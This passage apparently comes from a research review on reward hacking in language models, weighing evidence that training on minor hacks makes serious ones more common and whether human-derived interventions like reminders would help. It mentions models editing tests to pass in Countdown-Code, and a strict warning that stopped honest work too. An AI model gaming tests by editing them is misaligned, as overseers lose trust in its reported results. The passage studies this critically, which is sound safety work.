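Dunn and colleagues found that training on minor hacks made serious ones more common, which gives developers some reason to take minor hacks seriously. But the advice to avoid a gradual rise in severity rests only on an analogy with people, and the human evidence is inconsistent. Reeck and Ariely reanalysed one of Welsh and colleagues' experiments and found that 26.1% of people ended up cheating continuously when opportunities to cheat increased gradually, compared with 6.5% when they came abruptly. With 92 participants in total,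 that is about 12 people compared with three. The gradual group also had more opportunities to cheat overall, so the difference may come from practice rather than the size of the steps. The experiments in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* found the opposite pattern.

Advice to give a model reminders, pauses or a record of its own conduct also comes mainly from research on people. A developer could easily try showing a model a running count of the tests it has edited, but researchers would need to test such measures on models first. The nearest equivalent in Countdown-Code was a warning in the prompt, and the stricter version stopped both the cheating and the honest work.
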